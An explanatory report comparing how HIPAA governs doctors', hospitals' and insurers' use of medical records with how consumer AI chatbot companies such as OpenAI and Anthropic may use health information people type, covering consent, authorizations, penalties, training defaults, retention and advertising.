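# Medical records and AI chatbots: who may use personal data, and on what terms

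## What is being compared, and why does the comparison arise?

A medical record is the file that a doctor, hospital or health insurer keeps about a patient. An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, and the company that runs it usually keeps the conversations. A medical record and a chatbot conversation can contain the same facts about the same illness, but in the United States they fall under different laws. The main federal rules on medical privacy come from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and apply to organisations that provide or pay for health care. They usually do not apply to a company that offers a chatbot to the public. What that company may do with a conversation depends mostly on its own terms of service and privacy policy, and on general consumer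 law.

The comparison matters more than it did a few years ago because people now tell chatbots much of what they tell doctors, and AI companies have started building products for this use. CyberScoop, a computer security news site, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched health products within about a year.

### What each side holds

Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "My back has hurt since the car accident." The doctor writes a note with the complaint, the examination findings, a suspected cause and a plan. Staff add the patient's blood pressure and current medicines. If the doctor orders an X-ray, the images and the radiologist's report join the file. The clinic also records a code for the diagnosis (M54.50 stands for low back pain) and another for the type of visit. It puts both codes on a claim, the bill it sends to the patient's health insurer, along with the patient's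 name, birth date and membership number, so the insurer has its own record of the visit. The claim often passes through a clearinghouse, a company that converts claims into a standard format.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which writes and enforces the HIPAA privacy rules, calls the core of this material the "designated record set". It includes a provider's medical and billing records and a health plan's enrolment, payment, claims and case-management records. Patients have a right to see and copy most of it, but not a therapist's separate psychotherapy notes.

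Suppose the same person types the same sentence into a chatbot at home. The company holds the message and the chatbot's reply, word for word, along with any file the person uploads, such as a photograph of the X-ray report. Many chatbots also save "memories", short notes from one conversation that the software uses in later ones ("has back pain after a car accident"). The company has account data as well, such as an email address and payment details, and usage data, such as the time of each session and the device. In the United States, ChatGPT users can link their hospital records too.

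A clinician writing a medical record selects and condenses, leaving out much of what the patient said. A chat log contains the person's own words, unedited, and sometimes includes things they would not have said in a clinic. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 18% of US adults use chatbots to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Chats also cover administrative matters. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counted 1.6 to 1.9 million ChatGPT messages a week about health insurance, including claims, billing and eligibility.

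### How many people ask chatbots about health

More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). That is about 30% more than the 230 million in January reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Also in January, Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reported OpenAI's daily count of more than 40 million people, with health care accounting for over 5% of all ChatGPT messages. All these figures come from OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to show strong demand.

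Independent research also shows that people often discuss health with chatbots. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that 65,689 American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest of 28 subjects and the main one in 10.2% of conversations. A broader count that includes emotional support came to 22%. Among participants, 49% had at least one conversation in which health was the main or a secondary subject. Participants volunteered their chats, so they may not be representative of ChatGPT users, and people with very private information in their chats were probably less likely to volunteer.

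For the Pew survey, Kikuchi and colleagues questioned a nationally representative panel of 3,488 adults in June 2026, so they did not need access to anyone's chats. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 22% to learn more about a doctor's diagnosis and 20% to understand lab results. Among the users, 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable.

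The newest figure is an OpenAI estimate that Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about health care for someone else between 9 and 29 October 2026 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*, 2026). January's figure of 40 million counted people per day, worldwide, so the two aren't comparable. The patient in these messages is a parent, a child or a friend, who may never have agreed to anything with OpenAI.

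### The terms

HIPAA binds *covered entities*: health plans, claims clearinghouses, and care providers that bill electronically. The clinic in the example is one because it sends its claims by computer. A doctor who takes only cash and never sends an electronic claim or eligibility query is not one, even if they use email. A *business associate* is a contractor, such as a billing company, that handles patient data for a covered entity. HIPAA binds it through a written business associate agreement, which cannot allow the contractor to do anything the privacy rules forbid.

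*Protected health information* is identifiable health information that a covered entity or its business associate holds, whether on paper, on a computer or in speech. The note about the patient's back is an example, as long as something in it could identify the patient. *De-identified data* is health information stripped of identifying details to a legal standard, such as a table of back-pain visits without names, birth dates or addresses. HHS accepts two methods. Either a qualified statistician formally determines that the data do not identify anyone, or the organisation removes a specified list of identifiers and has no actual knowledge that the rest could identify a person. HIPAA does not restrict de-identified data.

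Three terms describe whether and how a person is asked about a use of their data. A *permitted use* is one the law allows without asking, such as a clinic sending a claim to the patient's insurer. An *authorization* is the specific, signed and revocable permission that HIPAA requires for uses it does not otherwise permit. A clinic needs one, for example, before it sends a patient's chart to a life insurer that is deciding on coverage. *Consent* is the general word for a person's agreement to a use of their data, and laws differ on how specific and informed it must be. Under HIPAA, a clinic may choose whether to ask patients to sign a consent form for treatment and billing uses, and how to word it.

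The form that most patients remember signing may instead be an acknowledgment that they received a *notice of privacy practices*, a document that describes how a provider may use and disclose health information. Providers must give patients this notice and try in good faith to get the signature. If a clinic fails to get one, it writes down why.

A *consumer AI service* is a chatbot or assistant that a person uses under the company's own terms, such as ChatGPT on a personal account. A chatbot that a hospital gives its patients under a contract with the developer is not a consumer service, even if it uses the same model. *Model training* means using data to build or improve an AI model. Adjusting next year's model on the saved conversation about the person's back is training, but answering the person's question is not. *Secondary use* means any use of data beyond the purpose for which the person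 gave it, such as model training or a hospital's research on old charts.

Under an *opt-out default*, data is used unless the person acts to stop it. For example, a hospital may list a patient in the directory that visitors consult, provided the patient had a clear chance to object. ChatGPT has a setting that controls model training, and any such setting is an opt-out default if it starts switched on. A *data broker* is a company that collects and sells information about people with whom it has no direct relationship, such as one that compiles lists of likely back-pain sufferers from shopping records.

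### Protection by holder and protection by kind of data

Whether HIPAA protects information depends on who holds it. *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls this an "entity-based" framework. It contrasts this with the "data-based" frameworks of state consumer privacy laws, where protection depends on the type of information and where the person lives.

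The practical effect is easiest to see by following one sentence, "My back has hurt since the car accident," from place to place.

| Where the sentence ends up | Does HIPAA protect it? |
|---|---|
| The notes of a clinic that bills electronically | Yes. The clinic is a covered entity. |
| The health insurer's claims file | Yes. A health plan is a covered entity. |
| The files of the clinic's billing contractor | Yes. The contractor is a business associate. |
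| The car insurer's file | No. A car insurer is not a health plan. |
| A hospital's personnel file on one of its own nurses | No. HIPAA excludes records that a hospital keeps as an employer. |
| A search engine's logs | No. The search company is not a covered entity. |
| A conversation with a consumer AI service | No, for the same reason. |

The personnel file is perhaps the most telling row, since a hospital can hold the same sentence about a nurse both in a patient record, which HIPAA covers, and in a personnel file, which it does not. This gap predates chatbots. *HIPAA and Its Limits*, a Coastal Carolina University teaching page, gives web searches as an ordinary example of health information that companies may use like any other tracking data, subject to state law.

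The "P" in HIPAA stands for portability, as Engadget's *HIPAA protects health data privacy* points out, and the relevant part of the 1996 act dealt with the electronic exchange of health information. Congress gave itself three years to pass a separate privacy law but did not do so, which left HHS to write the rules. The department proposed a rule in November 1999, received more than 52,000 public comments, published the final version in December 2000 and revised it in 2002. The rule could cover only the kinds of organisation that the statute reached. *GDPR, CCPA's potential impact on federal health care privacy*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, therefore calls it a "limited scope" rule that has had gaps from the beginning. The traditional health care industry once held most health information, but many other companies now hold it too, so those gaps matter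 more.

State laws fill part of the gap that HIPAA leaves. Washington's My Health My Data Act is the best-known law specific to consumer health data, and most such laws aim mainly to protect health data that HIPAA does not cover, according to Stanford Law School's *Digital Diagnosis* (2025). Two people who type the same sentence into the same chatbot can therefore have different rights if one lives in Washington and the other in a state with no such law. Some state laws also overlap with HIPAA. Texas and California apply HIPAA-like rules both to HIPAA's covered entities and to a broad range of other organisations. In IAPP's *Why health care privacy is a mess*, a health privacy lawyer calls the overlapping laws "virtually impossible to make sense of".

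### Two intuitions and four questions

Many people's first reaction is that clinics and AI chatbots handle personal information in much the same way. Both need it to do their work, since a doctor cannot treat back pain without hearing about it and a chatbot cannot answer a question nobody has typed. Both then use the information by default. HIPAA lets a clinic use a record for treatment, payment and a broad category of "health care operations" without asking the patient. Both also put the details in a document that few people read closely, which is a notice of privacy practices for the clinic and a privacy policy for the chatbot. On this view, a patient who worries about ChatGPT but signs the clinic's forms without reading them is being inconsistent.

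The opposite reaction is that doctors are bound by law and a professional duty of confidentiality, while AI companies are bound mostly by their own promises. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Axios for *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* that outside HIPAA "it's up to each company to set the rules" on health data. In *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA*, the privacy advocacy group EPIC excerpted an article that argues more bluntly that a hospital cannot sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, whereas OpenAI faces no such federal constraint and can change its terms at any time.

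A hospital may use a patient's records for marketing if the patient signs an authorization. An AI company's promises also carry some legal weight. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects that regulators may enforce what companies say publicly about health data. The default terms are set differently in each case. The US Department of Health and Human Services limits what a clinic may do without a patient's permission, and the clinic cannot widen those limits by rewriting its notice. An AI company drafts its own terms, within the limits of consumer law and state law.

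So the disagreement is hard to settle in general, and it helps to split it into four questions that apply equally to a clinic and to a chatbot company:

- Who may use the data? The sentence about the back might stay with the organisation that received it, or it might reach contractors, insurers, advertisers or a court.
- For what? Treating the patient or answering the question is the obvious purpose. Research, marketing and model training are secondary uses.
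- With what choice? The organisation may have to ask first, may only have to offer a way out, or may have no duty to offer a choice at all. HIPAA contains all three arrangements, for different uses.
- With what remedy? A patient who thinks a clinic has misused a record can complain to HHS, which can impose civil penalties. What a chatbot user can do depends much more on the company's terms and on the state in which the user lives.

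## What may doctors, hospitals and health insurers do with a record without asking?

The HIPAA Privacy Rule prohibits a covered entity from using protected health information (handling it inside the organisation) or disclosing it (passing it to someone outside) unless the rule permits or requires it. The exceptions are broad and cover most everyday uses and disclosures of medical records.

The rule is in HHS's *Security and Privacy* regulations, Part 164 of Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Section 164.506 lets covered entities use records for treatment, payment and health care operations without the patient's agreement. Section 164.512 does the same for a list of purposes with a public benefit, such as disease control. Section 164.510 covers a few situations, such as a conversation with a relative, in which the patient should have a chance to object. Almost everything else needs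 an authorization under section 164.508. For the patient whose back has hurt since a car accident, the rules apply roughly as follows.

| What the clinic does with the record | What it needs from the patient |
|---|---|
| Sends the chart to a spine specialist | Nothing |
| Sends the diagnosis code to the health insurer | Nothing |
| Checks whether its doctors order too many X-rays | Nothing |
| Reports the injury as state workers' compensation law requires, if the accident happened at work | Nothing |
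| Explains the exercises to a husband or wife who came along | A chance to object |
| Sends the chart to a life insurer | A signed authorization |
| Takes a drug company's money to send the patient an advertisement for a painkiller | A signed authorization |

The rows marked "nothing" show what the Privacy Rule permits, not what it requires. The rule requires a covered entity to disclose a record only when the patient asks for it or HHS needs it for an investigation. If a clinic must disclose a record for any other reason, such as a court order, the obligation comes from some other law.

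### Treatment, payment and operations

In its official guidance, *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations*, HHS defends letting doctors, hospitals and insurers use records for these three purposes without asking. It argues that doctors cannot treat patients and insurers cannot pay for care without records, and that many patients already expect their information to be available for both and, to some extent, for running the business.

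Treatment includes referrals and consultations between providers. A family doctor can send the whole chart to a specialist, even a cash-only specialist not covered by HIPAA. Payment covers more than billing. An insurer can review whether an X-ray was medically necessary, and a clinic can use a collection agency to pursue an unpaid bill. The clinic can also report the debt to a credit bureau, but it may share only a short list of identifying details and the payment history.

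Health care operations is the least familiar of the three and the widest. The definition has six groups of activities:

- **Quality and coordination:** assessing and improving the quality of care, work on the health or costs of whole populations, case management and care coordination.
- **Staff:** reviewing the competence of clinicians, training students and employees, accreditation and licensing.
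- **Insurance contracts:** underwriting (deciding whether and at what price to insure someone), renewing or replacing health coverage, and reinsurance.
- **Checking:** medical review, legal services, audits and fraud detection.
- **Planning:** business planning and development, including analyses of cost.
- **Management:** general administration, customer service, internal grievances, the sale or transfer of the business, fundraising for the organisation itself, and the creation of de-identified data, which HIPAA does not restrict.

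Some permitted uses would probably surprise the patient with the sore back. A medical student or the hospital's lawyers may read the chart, and if another company buys the clinic, the chart goes with it. The hospital's fundraisers may use the patient's name and dates of care to ask for a donation, but each appeal must explain how to opt out of further ones.

HHS treats the list as closed, so a hospital cannot add a seventh group by rewriting its privacy notice. Studies whose main aim is general knowledge count as research and fall under different rules. Most health insurers may not use genetic information for underwriting. One covered entity may share a record for another's operations only if both have or had a relationship with the patient, and then only for quality-related work or to detect fraud. But "general administrative activities" can be read broadly, and the organisation is the first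 to decide what fits the phrase.

HHS widened the definition of operations in a final rule published on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, operations include coordinating care for an individual as well as for populations, according to *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, a law firm's summary (Hellman, 2026). The rule also expressly lets covered entities share information with social services agencies and community organisations for that purpose. If the back pain keeps the patient from cooking or shopping, for instance, the clinic could contact a local group that delivers meals. Covered entities have until 19 July 2027 to comply with the rule as a whole.

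Two kinds of record get stronger protection. Psychotherapy notes kept separate from the rest of the medical record need the patient's authorization even for most treatment, payment and operations, unless the therapist who wrote them is using them to treat the patient. Records from substance-use treatment programmes come under a separate federal regulation, Part 2, which relies much more on the patient's written consent.

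### Purposes with a public benefit

Section 164.512 has the same twelve headings as the first version of the rule, HHS's *Standards for Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2000). Several protect other people's health, allowing a doctor to report an infectious disease to the health department, warn someone about a serious threat, or give an organ bank the details it needs for a transplant. Others cover victims of abuse or neglect, coroners and funeral directors, government audits, military and national security functions, workers' compensation, and any disclosure that another law requires. Courts, police and research have a heading each.

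Each permitted use has its own conditions. Researchers who use identifiable records without patients' authorization usually do so under a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. The board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy and that the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver and the records. For workers' compensation, doctors, hospitals and insurers may share records only as far as the state's compensation law allows.

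In 2024, HHS tried to tighten this part of the rule by restricting disclosures for investigations into lawful reproductive care (Federal Register, *HIPAA Privacy Rule to Support Reproductive Health Care Privacy*). A federal judge in Texas struck the change down in June 2025. According to HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, the judge found that HHS had exceeded its authority and limited the states' ability to enforce their own laws, and HHS did not appeal. This is one district court's ruling, but it suggests that HHS may have limited room to narrow these permissions even though it controls the rule.

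### The minimum necessary standard

Permission to use a record does not always cover all of it. Under the minimum necessary standard, a covered entity must make reasonable efforts to limit what it uses, discloses or requests to what it needs for the purpose. The clerk who bills for the back-pain visit needs the diagnosis code, the date and the insurance number, but not the note about the patient's drinking. Organisations must decide which jobs require access to which information, and they may not hand over an entire medical record unless they can specifically justify it.

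HHS deliberately made a large exception to the standard, which does not apply when a provider requests or receives a record for treatment. The specialist can therefore get the note about drinking along with everything else, on the theory that a doctor can't know in advance which detail will matter. The standard also does not apply to disclosures that the patient has authorized or that another law requires.

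Elsewhere, the standard's effect depends on the organisation's own judgment. The clinic decides what is necessary, and it may usually accept another covered entity's word that it is requesting no more than it needs. The standard does at least apply to the new disclosures to community organisations, as Hellman notes, so the meal-delivery group should get an address and perhaps a dietary restriction, but not an X-ray.

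### What needs an authorization

If no permission applies, the covered entity needs an authorization. The regulation also specifically requires one for most uses of psychotherapy notes, most marketing, and the sale of protected health information. A doctor may still recommend a product face to face or hand out a cheap promotional gift without an authorization.

A valid authorization is much more specific than the form a patient signs at the front desk. It must be in plain language and must contain:

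- a specific description of the information;
- who may disclose it, and who may receive it;
- each purpose, although "at the request of the individual" is enough when the patient starts the process;
- a date or event on which the permission ends (for research, this can be the end of the study or "none");
- the patient's signature and the date;
- a statement that the patient can revoke it in writing, and how;
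- a statement of whether the organisation may withhold care or coverage if the patient doesn't sign;
- a warning that the recipient might pass the information on and that HIPAA might no longer protect it.

A provider generally may not refuse to treat someone for declining to sign an authorization. Exceptions include treatment within a research trial and an examination done only to produce a report for an employer. Revoking an authorization does not undo what the organisation has already done in reliance on it.

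A general consent form cannot replace this document: HHS does not accept one where the rule calls for an authorization.

The rule against pressuring patients to sign a release applies to the clinic but not to the company that receives the record. HIPAA does not govern life insurers, so a life insurer can decline to consider an applicant who will not sign. The applicant must then either release the chart or go without the policy. The applicant still has more choice than a patient has over the claims file, and knows who will receive the chart and why.

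### How asking became optional

HHS took three positions on consent in under three years. Its November 1999 proposal would have let covered entities use records for treatment, payment and operations without asking, and would have barred them from requiring a signature for those purposes unless another law required it. The department reasoned that people who need care will sign whatever the clinic gives them, so their signatures are neither informed nor voluntary.

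Many commenters disagreed, and the December 2000 rule went the other way. In it, HHS called privacy "a fundamental right" and said that intrusions on information raise concerns similar to those raised by physical intrusions, which the law limits through informed consent. Section 164.506, which now grants the permission, then required doctors and hospitals with a direct treatment relationship to get the patient's written consent before using a record for treatment, payment or operations. Health insurers did not have to get consent. A provider could refuse to treat a patient who would not sign.

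The federal consent requirement soon drew practical complaints. Pharmacists pointed out that they would be unable to start filling a prescription phoned in by a doctor until the patient came in and signed a form. Hospitals would be unable to use a referring doctor's information to schedule an operation before the patient's first visit. Clinicians who gave advice by telephone might never meet the patient, and ambulance crews would have to get signatures after an emergency. In August 2002, eight months before most organisations had to comply with the rule, HHS made consent optional, so no one ever had to follow the requirement.

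Patient advocates and many mental health professionals objected. They argued that people would be less candid with a doctor if they had no say over who else received the information, and that HHS could have solved the pharmacy problem with a few narrow exceptions. Some of them sued, but a federal appeals court rejected their constitutional challenge in 2005 because the rule allows private organisations to share records but does not require them to.

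A consent form gives patients little control if a clinic can refuse to treat them without it, and here HHS's 1999 argument seems right. But the form did give patients a chance to ask a question or decide to go elsewhere, and the objectors were right that HHS could have kept it for ordinary planned visits when it dropped the requirement in 2002. State law provides some evidence that this is workable. HIPAA leaves stricter state laws in force, and Minnesota has long required a patient's signed consent before a provider releases records to most outsiders, including many other providers, with exceptions for emergencies.

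The 2002 revision replaced consent with a signed acknowledgment of the privacy notice, and the November 2026 rule abolishes the acknowledgment as well. The change took nearly six years from proposal to final rule (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). HHS presented the rule as a way to cut paperwork and help care coordination. Paula Stannard, who directs the HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, is "convinced" that it will improve the sharing of health data, Hughes (2026) reported in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*. Once the change takes effect in 2027, federal privacy law will no longer require providers to seek a patient's signature for routine uses of the record. Clinics may keep their forms, and some state laws or insurers' contracts may require them to.

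### What the patient gets instead

The patient still gets the notice of privacy practices, and a covered entity may use the record only in ways consistent with it. HHS prescribes much of the notice's content and sometimes changes it. According to Mondaq's *Critical Deadline to Update Notices of Privacy Practices*, covered entities had to revise their notices by 16 February 2026 to address substance-use records, and the new rule adds a contact person or office with whom patients can discuss the notice.

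The right of access is stronger, because the clinic has to act on it. The clinic must give patients their record within 30 days of a request, with one possible extension of 30 more. From 19 July 2027 the basic limit falls to 15 calendar days. Hellman lists several other changes: a request by email, portal or app will count as a written request, copies through a portal or health app must be free, and a clinic may not insist on notarised forms where an easier identity check is practicable. Clinics that charge for other copies must post their prices.

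A patient can also ask for an amendment, for example if a note dates an accident to 2016 when it happened in 2026. The clinic has 60 days to respond and can extend that once by 30 days. It may refuse if it believes the record is accurate and complete, or usually if someone else wrote the entry. After a refusal, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must link to the disputed entry. Corrections normally add to a chart and leave the original in place.

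Patients may ask a clinic to restrict how it uses their information for treatment, payment or operations, but the clinic may refuse. Since 2013 there has been one exception. If the patient pays for a service in full out of pocket, the provider must honour a request not to tell the health insurer about it, unless another law requires the disclosure. This is the closest HIPAA comes to an enforceable opt-out from routine sharing. Providers must also accommodate reasonable requests about how they contact a patient, such as calling at work instead of at home.

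Patients can find it hard to learn afterwards who received their records. A patient can request a list of disclosures from the past six years, but it leaves out those made for treatment, payment and operations, as well as any the patient authorized. The list therefore omits most of the sharing that happens without asking the patient. Congress told HHS in 2009 to close part of this gap, but a 2011 proposal to do so was never adopted.

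A patient who suspects a violation can complain to the clinic or to HHS, normally within 180 days of learning about the problem. The clinic is not allowed to retaliate.

### No right to erase, and no right to sue under HIPAA

HIPAA gives patients no general right to have a record deleted, and providers often could not delete one because other laws require them to keep records. HIPAA requires organisations to keep their own privacy paperwork for six years but sets no minimum period for medical records. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, requires hospitals to keep medical records for at least five years, and Texas requires doctors to keep them for seven years after the last treatment.

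There are good reasons for these duties. The next doctor needs to know about a drug allergy even if the patient has forgotten it. Insurers and Medicare need evidence that the care they paid for took place. In a malpractice suit, both the patient and the doctor need the chart. The right of access would also mean little if a clinic could throw the record away first. A person might reasonably accept all this for the back-pain note and still want an old psychiatric diagnosis erased. HIPAA only lets them request an amendment, which fails if the entry is accurate.

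A patient also cannot sue a clinic for violating HIPAA. Congress left enforcement to HHS and, since 2009, to state attorneys general, and courts have consistently found no private right to sue in the statute. Patients can still bring claims under state law, for negligence or breach of confidentiality, and some state courts accept HIPAA's requirements as evidence of the care a clinic owed. Such claims can succeed. Lehigh Valley Health Network, a hospital group hit by ransomware in February 2023, settled a class action before it reached a settlement with HHS on 29 October 2026 (Fisher, 2026, *Ransomware Fallout*).

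### Penalties in practice

HHS's civil penalties have four tiers, based on how much the organisation was to blame. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) set the current amounts, which took effect on 28 January. M3 Insurance's *HHS Increases Penalties for Inflation* gives a range of $145 to $73,011 per violation for the lowest tier, which applies when the organisation did not know about the violation. Prospyr's *HHS Raises HIPAA Violation Penalties Effective January 28, 2026* gives a minimum of $73,011 per violation for the highest tier, which covers wilful neglect that the organisation failed to correct. Both sources give a yearly cap of $2,190,294, although HHS announced in 2019 that it would apply much lower caps to the less serious tiers. The White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* has since called off the next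 annual increase, so these amounts probably still stand.

The Department of Justice can also prosecute people who knowingly obtain or disclose records in violation of HIPAA. They face up to ten years in prison if they meant to sell the information or use it for commercial advantage, personal gain or malicious harm.

Most cases end in a settlement, and the money goes to the government. In June 2026 the employee health plans of Spencer Gifts, a chain of novelty shops, settled a ransomware investigation (HHS, 2026). In August OSF HealthCare, a hospital system based in Illinois, paid $552,250 over HIPAA violations connected with a ransomware breach (Jaeger, 2026, *OSF Healthcare pays $552,250 for HIPAA violations from ransomware breach*). On 27 August Azul Vision, an eye-care company, settled a case about a patient's right of access. Fisher (2026), in *Record Access Remains an Issue*, called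 it the first such settlement of the year and wrote that settlements overall had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half.

Counting the Lehigh Valley case, three of the settlements followed ransomware attacks and one was about access, so all four involved failures to keep records safe or to hand them over. A patient who objects that the hospital used their chart to train students, or passed it to the company that bought the clinic, would usually have no violation to report.

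## What do AI services' terms let them do with what people type?

HIPAA sets out what a clinic may do with a patient's records without asking, but an AI company writes its own list. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, names nine purposes for which the company uses personal data, which includes whatever people type into ChatGPT. Some are similar to a clinic's uses of a chart, such as providing the service, preventing fraud and complying with the law. Others go further, such as personalising the advertisements on ChatGPT's free plan and on Go, a low-cost paid plan.

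When someone types "My back has hurt since the car accident" into ChatGPT, the permitted use that matters most is "to improve and develop our Services and conduct research", which OpenAI says includes training its models. This purpose is about as broad as HIPAA's "health care operations", and under either one the organisation need not ask again before each use. ChatGPT users can turn off the use of their messages for training, an option patients don't have when their records are used for health care operations.

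### What the largest developers' terms allowed in 2025

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, compared the terms of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other documents. They also opened an account with each chatbot to find anything that appeared only in the sign-up screens or settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand against a list of practices drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which binds all six companies when they serve Californians. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

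The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train models on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot saying that the company may keep and review chats to improve its services, "including AI models". They also assumed that a company that "may" train on data does so unless it ruled the practice out. This is a reasonable way to find out what companies have reserved the right to do, but it cannot show how much of anyone's chat history was used to train a model.

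The companies differed more in how long they kept chats. Google kept Gemini conversations for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36 months. Meta set no period and kept information "as long as we need it". King and colleagues classed Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, but added that all six companies seemed to keep some chats without a time limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

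Google and OpenAI disclosed that people may read chats as part of model training, and both warned users not to type anything they would not want others to see. Google kept reviewed chats for three years, separated from the user's account. Meta's contract workers told Business Insider that they routinely saw identifying details in the chats they reviewed. The reporters identified at least one person from chats that the workers showed them.

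California law treats health information as sensitive, but only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data from chats before training, such as names, addresses and "sensitive personal data". Removing these details may not be enough, because conversations contain so much context. For example, King and colleagues note that knowing someone has HIV reveals less than knowing they caught it by injecting drugs, and a person asking a chatbot for advice may well mention both.

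The companies also treated children's chats differently:

- Anthropic did not accept users under 18, but it did not check ages when people signed up.
- Microsoft accepted them and excluded the chats of signed-in users under 18 from training.
- Google trained on the chats of teenagers from 13 only if they opted in.
- Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and described no separate treatment, so the researchers inferred that these companies probably trained on their chats.

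These rules all depend on the account holder's age, so when a parent asks about a child's illness, the settings on the parent's adult account apply.

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic joined the other five shortly before King and colleagues published their paper. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on consumers' chats, except those that its safety systems flagged or that users reported or explicitly offered.

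Anthropic reversed this position on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The change covered the Free plan and the paid Pro and Max plans. Existing users saw a pop-up window with the new terms and a training setting. After the deadline, which Anthropic moved from 28 September to 8 October, they had to choose a setting before they could continue using Claude. New users chose during sign-up. The change applied only to new or resumed chats, so an old conversation about back pain stayed out of training unless the user resumed it.

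Anthropic's pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller "Help improve Claude" switch that was already on, according to *Anthropic's Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025), from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India. A user who pressed "Accept" without changing the switch therefore agreed to training on their chats. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* told readers to turn the switch off before pressing the button.

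BGR also wrote that Anthropic would not turn on data collection automatically, which is true in the sense that nothing changed until the user responded. Anthropic describes the setting as opt-in in its help pages, where it uses chats if "you choose to allow us", and as opt-out in its privacy policy, where it may use them "unless you opt out". Either way, one click on a preset switch falls well short of a HIPAA authorization.

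Anthropic also raised its retention period from 30 days to five years for people who left the training switch on, and kept it at 30 days for everyone else. As Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains, the 30 days is the time the company takes to erase a chat from its storage systems after the user deletes it, while the five years applies to de-identified copies that Anthropic may hold for training. Chats that a user keeps in their history stay there in either case.

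The five-year period also covers feedback. Anthropic previously kept user-rated conversations for up to ten years, according to *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a paper on privacy risks in AI.

Anthropic said it expected real conversations to improve Claude's coding, analysis and reasoning, and to make its detection of scams and abuse more accurate, with fewer false alarms. When Loizos (2025) asked what had prompted the change for the TechCrunch report *Anthropic users face a new choice*, the company referred her to its announcement. Competition was probably another reason. Writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes to companies' terms, Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that other major providers already trained on chats unless users opted out.

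### OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms in 2026

Anthropic's latest privacy policy is dated 10 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a record kept by the tracking service ConductAtlas. The service's summaries are machine-written, but it also publishes the policy's January and July 2026 wording side by side, and the rule on training is the same in substance in both. OpenAI explains its rule in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). The two companies' consumer terms compare as follows.

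| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company train on consumer chats by default? | Yes | Yes, unless the user turns the setting off at sign-up or later |
| How can a user opt out? | Turn off training in the data controls, or choose "do not train on my content" in the privacy portal. Temporary Chat avoids training for one conversation. | Turn off "Help improve our AI models" in the privacy settings. An incognito chat avoids training for one conversation. |
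| How long does the company keep chats? | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. Temporary chats last up to 30 days. Safety or legal reasons can extend both periods. | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. De-identified training copies last up to five years, and chats flagged for breaking the rules up to two. |
| Who may read them? | Human reviewers, and vendors working on OpenAI's instructions | Staff who enforce the usage rules, staff who handle feedback, and a small number who work on training |
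| Do they inform advertising? | They can, on the Free and Go plans, subject to the user's settings | No. Claude carries no ads. |
| How can the terms change? | OpenAI posts a new version, and gives other notice if the law requires it | Anthropic posts a new version, and published the one for July 2026 a month in advance |

Anthropic tells users that its employees cannot see conversations by default, and lists feedback and rule enforcement as the exceptions. On a separate help page, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, Anthropic says that staff who work on training may also see chats if the user allows it. Anthropic removes the link to the user's email address or other account ID before anyone reviews those chats. On the same page, it advises people to be careful about sharing health records.

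OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic says it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data before training. Neither specifically promises to remove health information. OpenAI has separate terms for medical records that people connect to ChatGPT.

OpenAI began showing ads to US users in February 2026. Its policy includes the content of chats in the data it may use to personalise ads. Advertisers may also send OpenAI information about what people have bought from them, which helps OpenAI measure whether the ads worked. In *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, a WIRED report, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company does not share conversations with advertisers. OpenAI can still choose an ad for someone who mentions back pain without passing the message to the advertiser.

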